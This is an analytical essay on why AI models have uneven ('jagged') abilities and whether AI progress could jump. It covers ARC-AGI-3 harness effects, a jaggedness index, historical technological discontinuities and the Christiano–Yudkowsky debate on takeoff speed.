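The table compares some of Astra's results with those of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The other figures are OpenAI's own.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
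|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer, with partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness (unfamiliar puzzle games) | 62.7% | 7.8% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
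| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

Astra's higher score in mathematics than in office work doesn't show that it is much better at mathematics, because the people who write a test choose how hard it is. The same high jumper might clear a one-metre bar 98 times in 100 and a two-metre bar 41 times in 100. Reading across the rows is safer because it compares models on the same test. Astra is about 10 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the mathematics and 8 points behind on the expert questions, so the two models do have different strengths.

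ARC-AGI-3 looks like a better test of unevenness because it comes with data on human performance. In this third version of the puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work, the player explores a simple game without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried it on about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Compared with that, a score of 62.7% looks poor for a model that does research mathematics.

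However, the two percentages measure different things. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, while the 100% means that people could finish every game, not that each tester finished them all efficiently. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, and the estimate may cover different games from Astra's result. Still, Astra probably did at least as well as an ordinary player even in its weaker run.

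### Why one model has two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran both tests, with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task and determines what the model can see at each step.

The standard harness lets the model keep a record of its moves and any notes it wrote, but discards its private reasoning after every action. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest part. OpenAI's researchers noticed this in July 2026 while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The model had to work out the game afresh on each move. When they kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

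ARC Prize's provider adapter harness makes the same two changes for Astra.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. At the "none" setting, Astra should have little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably came from a better record of the game. ARC Prize introduced the better record and the retained reasoning together, so its results can't confirm this. TNW also warns against the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% that spread widely at the launch, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

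Other models may have the same problem. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.16% to 99.95% when it used the company's open-source harness. The company is advertising its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it, deciding for itself what to write down. That is reasonable, and shared conditions help in comparing models. But the human players kept their memories between moves, so the adapter allows a closer comparison with people. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels.

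OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has the same split. The blogger thezvi quotes ARC Prize's figures of 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### How uneven would a mind with a core be?

The argument from unevenness to "no core" assumes that a mind with a strong general ability would have a fairly flat profile. Suppose there are ten domains and that each has a loading of 0.8 on one general factor, g. With scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a model's score in domain i is

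score_i = 0.8 × g + 0.6 × e_i

where e_i is the part specific to that domain. The 0.6 follows from the scaling, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Any two domains then correlate at 0.64, and the first principal component explains about 68% of the variance, which is more than it usually does in people.

A single model has the same g in all ten domains, so only the 0.6 × e_i terms make its scores differ. If we draw ten numbers from a normal distribution, the largest and smallest are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart. The gap between the model's best and worst domains is therefore

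0.6 × 3.08 ≈ 1.85 standard deviations

on average. Consider a very strong model, with a g two standard deviations above the mean. Its scores average 1.6, and we would expect its best domain to be around 2.5 and its worst around 0.7. It beats more than 99% of models in the first and only about 75% in the second. A user who saw those two results would call the model jagged, although its general ability is the largest influence on every score.

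With no general factor at all, the average gap would be 3.08 standard deviations. Unevenness is therefore some evidence against a general factor, but only if the gap is larger than about 1.85. A gap of half a standard deviation would require loadings of nearly 0.99. Even a large gap would be evidence only about the factor, not about whether intelligence is one mechanism or many, because Godfrey Thomson's thousands of independent abilities can produce the same loadings as a single cause.

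### An index of jaggedness

To judge whether a profile is unusually uneven, someone has to put a number on it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to do so at Google DeepMind. They first compare the model with people on each task:

z_i = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They clip z_i so that it never goes above a limit C, such as 3, or below −C. Otherwise one vastly superhuman result would swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values across N tasks:

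J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z_i − average z)² )

A model that beats people by the same margin on every task has a J of 0, and so does one that is equally bad at everything. ΔJ, the change in J from one model to the next, shows whether the models in a series are becoming more even in their abilities.

In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on the AIME mathematics competition, where the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so its z is 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, the original grid puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8, so its z is −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z values, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z values are 2.29 and 0.47, which lowers J to 0.91.

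If people's abilities had the structure of the ten-domain case, a typical person's J would be a little under 0.6. The Gemini models look much more uneven, but two tasks are far too few for a fair comparison. Morris and colleagues chose the tasks to illustrate the method and don't endorse them as the right tests.

The example also shows some weaknesses in the index. A model that got every question right on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and therefore a J of 0.47, only because the human scores spread more widely on one test than on the other. The human groups also differ, because students qualify for the AIME through an earlier competition, while the figures for the puzzles describe a much broader group. Compared with ordinary adults, both Geminis would probably hit the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would still fall, but from a higher starting point, from about 2.0 for the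 older model to 1.3 for the newer one. Clipping also hides unevenness far above the human range, since a z of 4 and a z of 400 both count as 3.

Morris and colleagues also distinguish a bare model from a system that includes tools and an interface. Judging by the ARC-AGI-3 results, Astra would have quite a different profile in each harness. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economics paper by Gans (2026), recommends that companies publish performance by category of task, so that organisations can weight the results for their own work. The full profile is also more useful than J for the dispute about a core mechanism, because it shows which abilities are weak and gives some clue to the reason.

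### Practice where answers can be checked

Karpathy blames the weak spots on uneven training. *Jagged Intelligence*, a page of notes on his account, reports that laboratories rely heavily on reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Mathematics and code are easy to check, so models get most of their practice on them. Luck also affects which abilities improve. Karpathy attributes much of the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to somebody at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data.

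The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is consistent with this. Because the tests differ in difficulty, it helps to compare the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. The odds became about 8 times as high on FrontierMath Tier 4, 6 times on Terminal-Bench Science, where scores went from 22.4% to 64.6%, and 3 times on AutomationBench. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments, which may explain the AutomationBench gain. The odds hardly changed on LifeSciBench, a life-science test, where the score went from 59.9% to 60.3%. These comparisons are rough, since Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems and the highest achievable score on a test can be below 100%. But an improvement in one general ability should have raised the LifeSciBench score by more than this.

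This explanation helps the core view less than it seems to. It accounts for where models are strongest, but if practice on mathematics had improved a strong core, other subjects should have improved too. The depth of the weak spots partly reflects how little the training transferred, and transfer was also patchy in the experiments on smaller models. Someone who thinks the core is the learning procedure can answer that a gifted person who studies only mathematics won't know any medicine either. But that person would learn medicine quickly, so the important question is how much practice a model needs to fill a gap.

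### Missing parts

A mind could also have a good general mechanism but lack something the mechanism needs. A chess master who can't see the board and has nobody to call out the moves will lose to a beginner, but we would learn nothing about her skill from the loss. *The Shape of AI*, an essay by Mollick, makes a related argument using the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient", which means the one problem that holds back a whole technical system while the rest of it moves ahead.

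There is good evidence that limited memory holds leading models back. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 no points for storing new memories, and on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 37 points higher with a harness that supplied part of this missing ability. Astra's parameters were the same in both harnesses, so the gain came entirely from what it could keep.

Perception is a more complicated case. In a newsletter about Stanford's 2026 AI Index, TinyFish (2026) reports that a leading model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. On VIALS-AA, a test of scientific images, the best score was 64%, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A task counts towards this score only if the model gets it right in all three attempts. If every task were equally hard for the model, its success rate on a single attempt would be about 86%, since 0.86³ is roughly 0.64. Tasks vary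 in difficulty, so the single-attempt rate is between 64% and 86%, and the strict scoring makes the weakness look worse.

Poor visual perception may not fully explain the models' errors. The models could run code and inspect the images closely, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59% despite making 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Artificial Analysis found that models often gave wrong answers even after a long inspection. They may be unable to see the relevant detail, or they may see it and draw the wrong conclusion.

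The number of missing parts also matters. If memory and vision accounted for nearly all the weak spots, that would fit the core view well. But if every weak spot needed its own part, such as one for clocks and another for charts, the missing-parts explanation would amount to the toolbox view.

### A yardstick made for people

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that machines could do some things people find very hard but struggled with others that seem basic. According to Morris and colleagues, his explanation, now known as Moravec's paradox, was that high-level reasoning needs relatively little computation while low-level perception needs a great deal. People don't notice the work involved in seeing because hundreds of millions of years of evolution made it effortless, but our brains had no comparable preparation for arithmetic, so it feels difficult.

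So a list of "easy" and "hard" tasks is partly a description of the human brain. Morris and colleagues accept that jaggedness is a human-centred idea, and *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) also defines it relative to humans. People would look jagged too if they were measured against a pocket calculator, since they can recognise a friend from behind in a crowd but need a minute to multiply 47 by 86.

Measuring models in human standard deviations also distorts the size of the gaps. Nearly everybody is good at tasks like reading a clock, so human scores on them are close together. Suppose people average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that scores 50% is then eight standard deviations below average, which the index would clip to −3. Human scores on a hard mathematics competition vary widely, so a model needs an extraordinary result to land as many standard deviations above average.

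This weakens the argument that uneven abilities show there is no core mechanism, because even a perfectly general learner would look uneven to people if it lacked their built-in help with seeing and moving. But it can't explain why Astra and Fable 5.1 rank in opposite orders on mathematics and expert questions, since comparing one model with another involves no human standard. It also can't explain why LifeSciBench scores stayed flat while other scores rose.

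### The weak spots move

Some of the best-known weaknesses have shrunk greatly. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8%, 62.7% and then 70.3%. TinyFish reports that the best score on the original OSWorld rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, close to the human baseline of 72%. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic claims 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a different version of the benchmark.

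Even the old contrast between thinking and acting may be weakening. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a new test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. There is no human score for comparison, and Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks.

But the improved models are still uneven. Earlier in 2026, TinyFish concluded from the Stanford data that jaggedness wasn't obviously shrinking. In November, Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of long projects and wrote in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Fable built a website around a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick's checks found no major mistakes. But the first version was joyless,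 and the second turned the course into a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed such problems within minutes once Mollick pointed them out, but it found none of them on its own. It also wrote an economics paper with a clever research design that ran to 182 pages, because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

Reviewers of GPT-6.2 Astra describe something similar. thezvi credits it with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it can solve extremely hard problems but still misjudge what the user wanted. He quotes several people who were delighted with its mathematics, but also the media company Every, where nobody on the team loved the model and testers found its writing worse than before. These are impressions, and the reviewers chose their own tasks. Mollick admits he can't always tell whether a fault comes from the model's taste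 or from his instructions.

The direction of the change still favours Karpathy's explanation over the others. A program can check a proof or a spreadsheet, but it can't easily check whether a website is dull. Once a weakness has a good benchmark, laboratories can train against it, so the weaknesses that last tend to be those nobody knows how to score. Better memory might help a model remember what its user likes, but it wouldn't obviously help it recognise that 182 pages is too long.

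### What would separate the explanations

The explanations differ in what it should take to remove a weak spot, and in how far the improvement should spread.

| Explanation | What would remove a weak spot | What else should improve |
|---|---|---|
| No core | A great deal of practice at that task | Only very similar tasks |
| A core with uneven training | A little practice | Other tasks that draw on the same neglected subject, and later subjects just as quickly |
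| A core with missing parts | Supplying the part, with no further training | Every task that needs the part, at about the same time |
| A human yardstick | Judging difficulty by something other than human performance | Nothing, since the model hasn't changed |

To distinguish the first two rows, researchers could take a capable model, choose several subjects it is bad at for lack of training, and measure how many examples it needs to reach a good level in each. If it needed about as many for the fifth subject as a much weaker model did, its general ability would be contributing little to its learning. If the number was small, and smaller in stronger models, that would be good evidence for a core, even if the model's abilities were as uneven as ever at the start. The laboratory must have done no earlier training in these subjects, which outsiders can rarely check.

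The test for missing parts takes less compute because it needs no training. Researchers could give one model a better memory and run it on forty varied benchmarks instead of one set of puzzle games. If its scores rose a lot on most of the long tasks but changed little on the short ones, that would mean a single missing part had been limiting many abilities.

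## Which view would make AI progress jump?

If adding one missing part can improve many abilities at once, finding the whole core of intelligence might do the same on a far larger scale, and give one company a long lead before others could respond. But the core view doesn't always predict a jump, and the toolbox view sometimes predicts one.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of more than ten years, and calls those of more than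 a hundred years large. If a metric stays flat for a century and then jumps back to its old trend, it has no discontinuity on this measure.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump in technological progress. Over about a thousand years, people raised the power of explosives from roughly half that of TNT, by weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The earlier progress amounted to one doubling every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings, or some 5,500 years at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and gives around 7,000. Katja Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggested that the reason was physical. Atomic nuclei store about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical bonds do, and nothing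 lies in between, so nobody could have approached the bomb by steadily improving TNT.

The atomic bomb was not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive power. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Including a share of the whole Manhattan Project's cost raises the bomb's figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar.

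The other famous case is the *Great Eastern*, a British passenger ship launched in 1858. It was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat, and nobody built a longer one until 1899. Its iron hull is probably part of the explanation, since the biggest wooden warships of the time strained and leaked at about half its length. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* leaves open why it was so exceptional, and also mentions poor business sense as a possible factor. The ship lost money for years because there was never enough demand to fill it.

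If ships had been growing by a steady percentage each year, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the record sizes of Royal Navy ships better fit a hyperbola, which climbs ever more steeply and in this case would have reached infinity in about 1869. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 years early. This is a serious weakness of the method, because the size of a jump depends on which curve we judge the earlier points to have followed.

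Both inventions caused a jump in a narrow metric, which seems to be typical. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per metric for the 16 metrics that described a product feature, such as ship size or a gun's firing rate, and 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found only ten events that clearly put a metric more than a century ahead of an established trend, although the researchers had picked their 38 trends because they looked likely to contain jumps. Two of the trends were in AI, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its past rate of progress. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

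### Four predictions

The core view and the toolbox view each come in two versions that predict different patterns.

| What general ability depends on | Individual benchmarks | The average of many benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| A core that somebody finds whole | Jump at the same time | Jumps |
| A core that improves with scale | Rise smoothly together | Rises smoothly |
| Tools that work independently | Step up at different times | Rises smoothly |
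| Tools that must all work at once | Stay near zero, then climb quickly | Climbs late |

Suppose that a system's score on benchmark i is

score_i = a_i × core + content_i

where a_i is how much the benchmark depends on the core. If the core improves by r each year and nothing else changes, the score rises by a_i × r a year. A new design that improves the core by Δ (delta) at once raises the score by a_i × Δ. Dividing the second by the first gives Δ / r years of progress, and a_i cancels out. For example, if the core had been improving by 2 a year and suddenly gains 12, every benchmark advances by six years at once, whatever it tests.

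The jumps would be unequal because some benchmarks depend more on content than others. If better content had supplied half of the earlier progress on a test of case law, the same gain of 12 would equal only three years of progress there. So if someone found the whole core at once, many benchmarks should jump together, with the largest jumps where knowledge matters least.

The single-core view predicts a jump only if nobody has found the core yet. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that if general intelligence is one simple algorithm, finding it could cause a jump, but if researchers already have it, they may only need more hardware, which usually brings gradual progress. AI Impacts is sceptical that even finding the algorithm would cause a jump, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are rare. The algorithm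 would also have to work well on the hardware available when somebody found it. The transformer didn't fully meet that condition, since its advantage grew as companies bought more chips.

If general intelligence has a known core mechanism that improves with scale, progress is as smooth as the growth in spending on computing. Suppose that leading developers use four times as much computing each year, and that each quadrupling improves the core by the same amount. If one company then uses 64 times as much computing as the record-holder from a year earlier, it makes three years of progress in one. Scores on every benchmark jump two years ahead of the trend together, without any new idea. A simultaneous jump is therefore better evidence that a core exists than that someone has just discovered one.

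Many independent tools would produce smooth overall progress even if each one arrived quickly. If 1,000 equally useful tools each arrive at a random time over ten years, a typical year brings about 100, give or take 10. A benchmark that needs one particular tool stays flat and then jumps, while the average over all benchmarks rises at nearly the same pace every year. The theory that networks learn separate skills one by one explains smooth loss curves in the same way.

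### When every tool has to work

Many jobs fail if any part fails. Preparing a company's tax return might take ten tools, such as reading receipts, finding the right rule, doing the sums and filling in the form. If each tool works with probability p, independently of the others, the job succeeds with probability p^10.

| Reliability of each tool | Chance that all ten work |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
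| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising each tool's success rate from 0.50 to 0.80 takes a great deal of work, and the system still gets about nine returns in ten wrong. Raising each tool's rate from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the share of returns the system gets right from 0.11 to 0.60. A nearly useless system can therefore become quite useful in a short time without anyone finding a core, or even one important new tool.

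This may not count as a discontinuity. Suppose every tool gains 5 points of reliability a year, starting at 0.50. After six years the success rate has reached 0.11, an average rise of about 0.018 a year. The seventh year adds 0.09, which is five years of progress at that rate. But the success rate had also been growing about 2.2-fold each year, and it grows slightly less than that in the seventh. AI Impacts usually treats an upward-curving trend as exponential, so it would find no jump here. Customers might still experience a jump. A firm that needs the system to get half its returns right won't buy it until each tool reaches about 0.93, and may then hand over the whole job.

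The pattern is sharper when one tool lags behind. If a job needs ten tools, and nine work 95% of the time but the tenth works 5% of the time, the job succeeds about 3% of the time. Bringing the tenth up to 95% raises the job's success rate to about 60%. From outside, this could look like the discovery of a core mechanism, especially if many kinds of job need the tenth tool. But jobs that don't need it would hardly change.

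If all ten tools depend on one core, they are likely to fail together, for example on the same confusing receipt. In the extreme case they always fail together, and the success rate for the whole job equals p, the rate for each tool. It then rises from 0.80 to 0.95, whereas it would rise from 0.11 to 0.60 if the tools failed independently. A shared mechanism can therefore make progress on complicated jobs smoother than separate tools would, which is the opposite of what people usually expect from the two views.

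Transatlantic travel is a historical example of gradual progress producing a sudden jump. Ships were the fastest way across until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. As a way of carrying a military load across the ocean, their converted bomber was 351 years ahead of the earlier trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since the Wright brothers' first machine, which could do about 30 miles an hour in 1903. Grace calculates that that machine would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to fly far enough. The next 16 years of gains in speed affected the transatlantic record all at once, when planes could finally cover the roughly 1,600 miles between Newfoundland and Ireland.

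Somebody watching both trends could have predicted this. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, which must travel extremely fast just to cross an ocean. If AI has this structure, people who track the separate tools may foresee jumps that will surprise those who track only success on whole jobs.

The jump could be smaller if people do the part the machine is bad at. If an accountant takes over the tenth step and never makes a mistake, the whole task succeeds 63% of the time, so the system is already useful before anyone fixes the tenth tool. AI Impacts gives the example of navigation, which improved gradually because human drivers could use computers for directions long before cars could drive themselves. This doesn't work for every advantage a machine has, since a driver can follow a computer's directions but can't use its reaction time.

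The other is that businesses plan for thresholds. AI Impacts imagines that bullets become a hundred times more useful once they travel faster than 500 metres a second. Gun makers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed then jumps, but buyers pay so much more that value for money barely changes. The first atomic bombs fit this account fairly well, because they brought a vast gain in explosive power per kilogram but no clear gain per dollar. The account only works if developers can see the threshold in advance and know roughly what reaching it will cost.

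### How much could one advance contribute?

The argument about independent tools assumed that they were all equally useful, and real advances are not. The simplest form of the power law that Hanson had in mind for insights is a Pareto distribution, in which the share of advances larger than size x is

x^(−α), for x of 1 or more

A smaller α (alpha) gives a heavier tail, so very large advances are more common. If α is 2, one advance in 100 is larger than 10. If α is 0.5, one in 10 is larger than 100.

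Among n advances, the largest will typically be around the size that only one in n exceeds, which is n^(1/α). When α is greater than 1, the average advance has a finite size, α / (α − 1), so the total grows in proportion to n. The largest advance then supplies a share of roughly

n^(1/α) / (n × α / (α − 1))

If α is 2 and there are 100 advances, the largest is about 10 and the total is about 200, so the largest makes up 5% of the total. With 10,000 advances, the largest is about 100 and the total is about 20,000, so its share is 0.5%. As advances accumulate, the largest becomes a negligible part of the total.

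When α is below 1, the average never settles down. As the list grows, it is likely to include an advance large enough to change the average again, and the largest advance grows as fast as the total. The total is, on average, about 1 / (1 − α) times the largest advance, however long the list. At α = 0.5 it is about twice the largest, so one advance would typically account for around half or more of the combined value, whether there are a hundred advances or ten thousand. At α = 0.9 the total is about ten times the largest.

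People who expect a toolbox to improve smoothly are assuming, usually without saying so, that α is comfortably above 1. The assumption that one discovery will dwarf the rest is more natural if there is a core, because improving something that every task uses is worth more than improving something that few tasks use. But it doesn't strictly require a core, since a single tool could be that valuable.

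Nobody knows the exponent for AI, and a few dozen advances are too few to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1. The answer also depends on how people add up advances. Efficiency improvements multiply, so it makes sense to add their logarithms, and on that scale even a thousandfold gain is only about ten doublings. Counted this way, the transformer supplied about a quarter of the gains from algorithms and computing between 2012 and 2023.

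Progress in the technologies AI Impacts collected looks lumpier than it would if all tools contributed equally, but far less lumpy than an exponent of 0.5 would imply. Large, clear discontinuities accounted for 14% of progress in the average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. The researchers were looking for jumps, so the figures for technology in general are probably lower.

### One jump in an index of AI ability

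Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model, so it is a good place to look for a jump in general ability. The highest score rose by about 3.3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In September 2024, o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, raised it by 5.9 points.

At the earlier rate, 5.9 points would have taken about 1.8 years. Slightly less than three months had passed, or 0.23 years, so the discontinuity was

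5.9 / 3.3 − 0.23 ≈ 1.6 years

This is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. To reach that, o1-preview would have had to add almost 34 points.

The estimate is fragile because the earlier trend covers only 15 months and starts from GPT-4, which was itself a large advance. If the true rate before o1-preview was twice the estimate, the jump would shrink to about eight months.

The index also has no natural unit. A ton is the same amount on a small ship as on a large one, but nobody can check that the step from 126 to 130 represents as much ability as the step from 130 to 134. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't matter, because the trend and the jump would both grow tenfold, but stretching one end of the scale changes how early o1-preview appears. If every five points counted as a doubling of ability, and ability had been growing in a straight line, o1-preview would have been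 about 3.4 years early. On a scale based on the square root of each model's lead over GPT-4, it would have been about half a year early. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and we can't tell from the benchmarks which one is right.

The ten-year threshold may also be a poor fit for such a young field, because AI Impacts chose it for trends that often run for a century or more. AI moves so quickly that a jump of a year and a half could still give a company an important advantage. In this case the advantage lasted about four months, until DeepSeek caught up. The measure compares a model with the field's past, so it doesn't show how long the leader stays ahead.

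Of the four predictions, a weak form of the first best fits o1-preview. The average jumped, but writing improved much less than mathematics and programming. An index built mostly from questions with checkable answers will make such an advance look more general than it is.

### Do weaker versions come first?

Paul Christiano made the best-known argument against a sudden jump in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is nearly always easier to build than the thing itself. If the worse version would be almost as valuable, and many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would still transform the world, so he concluded that the world will already be changing very quickly by the time anybody has the incredibly powerful one.

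Under the test Christiano proposed, a takeoff is slow if the world's output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth several times faster than today's. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

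This argument doesn't depend on the toolbox view. A core that improves with scale would also have weaker versions, and they would arrive first.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that weaker versions will exist but needn't matter, because an earlier system can contain 95% of the technology and have much less than 10% of the effect. He argued that AlphaGo added few ideas to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. DeepMind's first AlphaFold led to AlphaFold 2, but only the second was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. He also said that a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations has almost no economic value. Such a car is a collection of tools that must all work, so this example supports a jump without assuming that intelligence has a core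 mechanism.

He still expected a jump. In his view, training neural networks on huge amounts of data had made it possible to build systems with broad but shallow ability, and a deeper mechanism that covers many domains remained to be found. Regulators and cautious customers might delay the shallow systems so long that somebody would find the deeper mechanism before those systems had doubled the size of the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. So he expected the world economy to grow at its usual pace until an AI could get around such obstacles, perhaps helped by improving itself.

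Christiano answered that inventions with a large effect usually start small. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then many companies were building aeroplanes. Few people had worked on flight earlier because there was little money in it. He treated nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI, and noted that they came from a country that already accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

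He conceded some ground on Go, first putting DeepMind's programs about five years ahead of trend and then revising his best guess to about ten, right at AI Impacts' threshold. He attributed the gap partly to how little anyone had spent on Go before. By his argument, such surprises should be rarer now that AI attracts enormous investment. Yudkowsky suspected that people can always find a metric afterward that makes a jump look predictable. The *Great Eastern* and the three versions of the o1-preview calculation support this suspicion, but people can also find a metric that makes ordinary progress look like a jump.

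The underlying disagreement was about how much the history of other technologies should count. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, started with about a 5% chance that AI would be an exception to the historical pattern and saw nothing about AI that should move him far from that. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, compared this to standing in a bookshop and doubting that it sells books because most shops don't. He thought the record of ships and steam engines was nearly irrelevant because general intelligence had already changed the world once, in humans. Shah said his crux was whether general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do. If so, there is still a core mechanism to be found all at once; otherwise, Christiano's weaker versions are already on sale.

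Christiano's economic test is hard to use because growth can stay ordinary for years whether AI is about to jump or is merely slow to spread. He therefore pressed Yudkowsky for a prediction that could be checked sooner, and in late 2021 they found one. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

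If we treat those numbers as what the two views predicted, the result favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. Someone who started with Christiano's one chance in three of a fast takeoff should then move to about one in two. That shift is probably too large, because fast but smooth progress would also have produced the medal.
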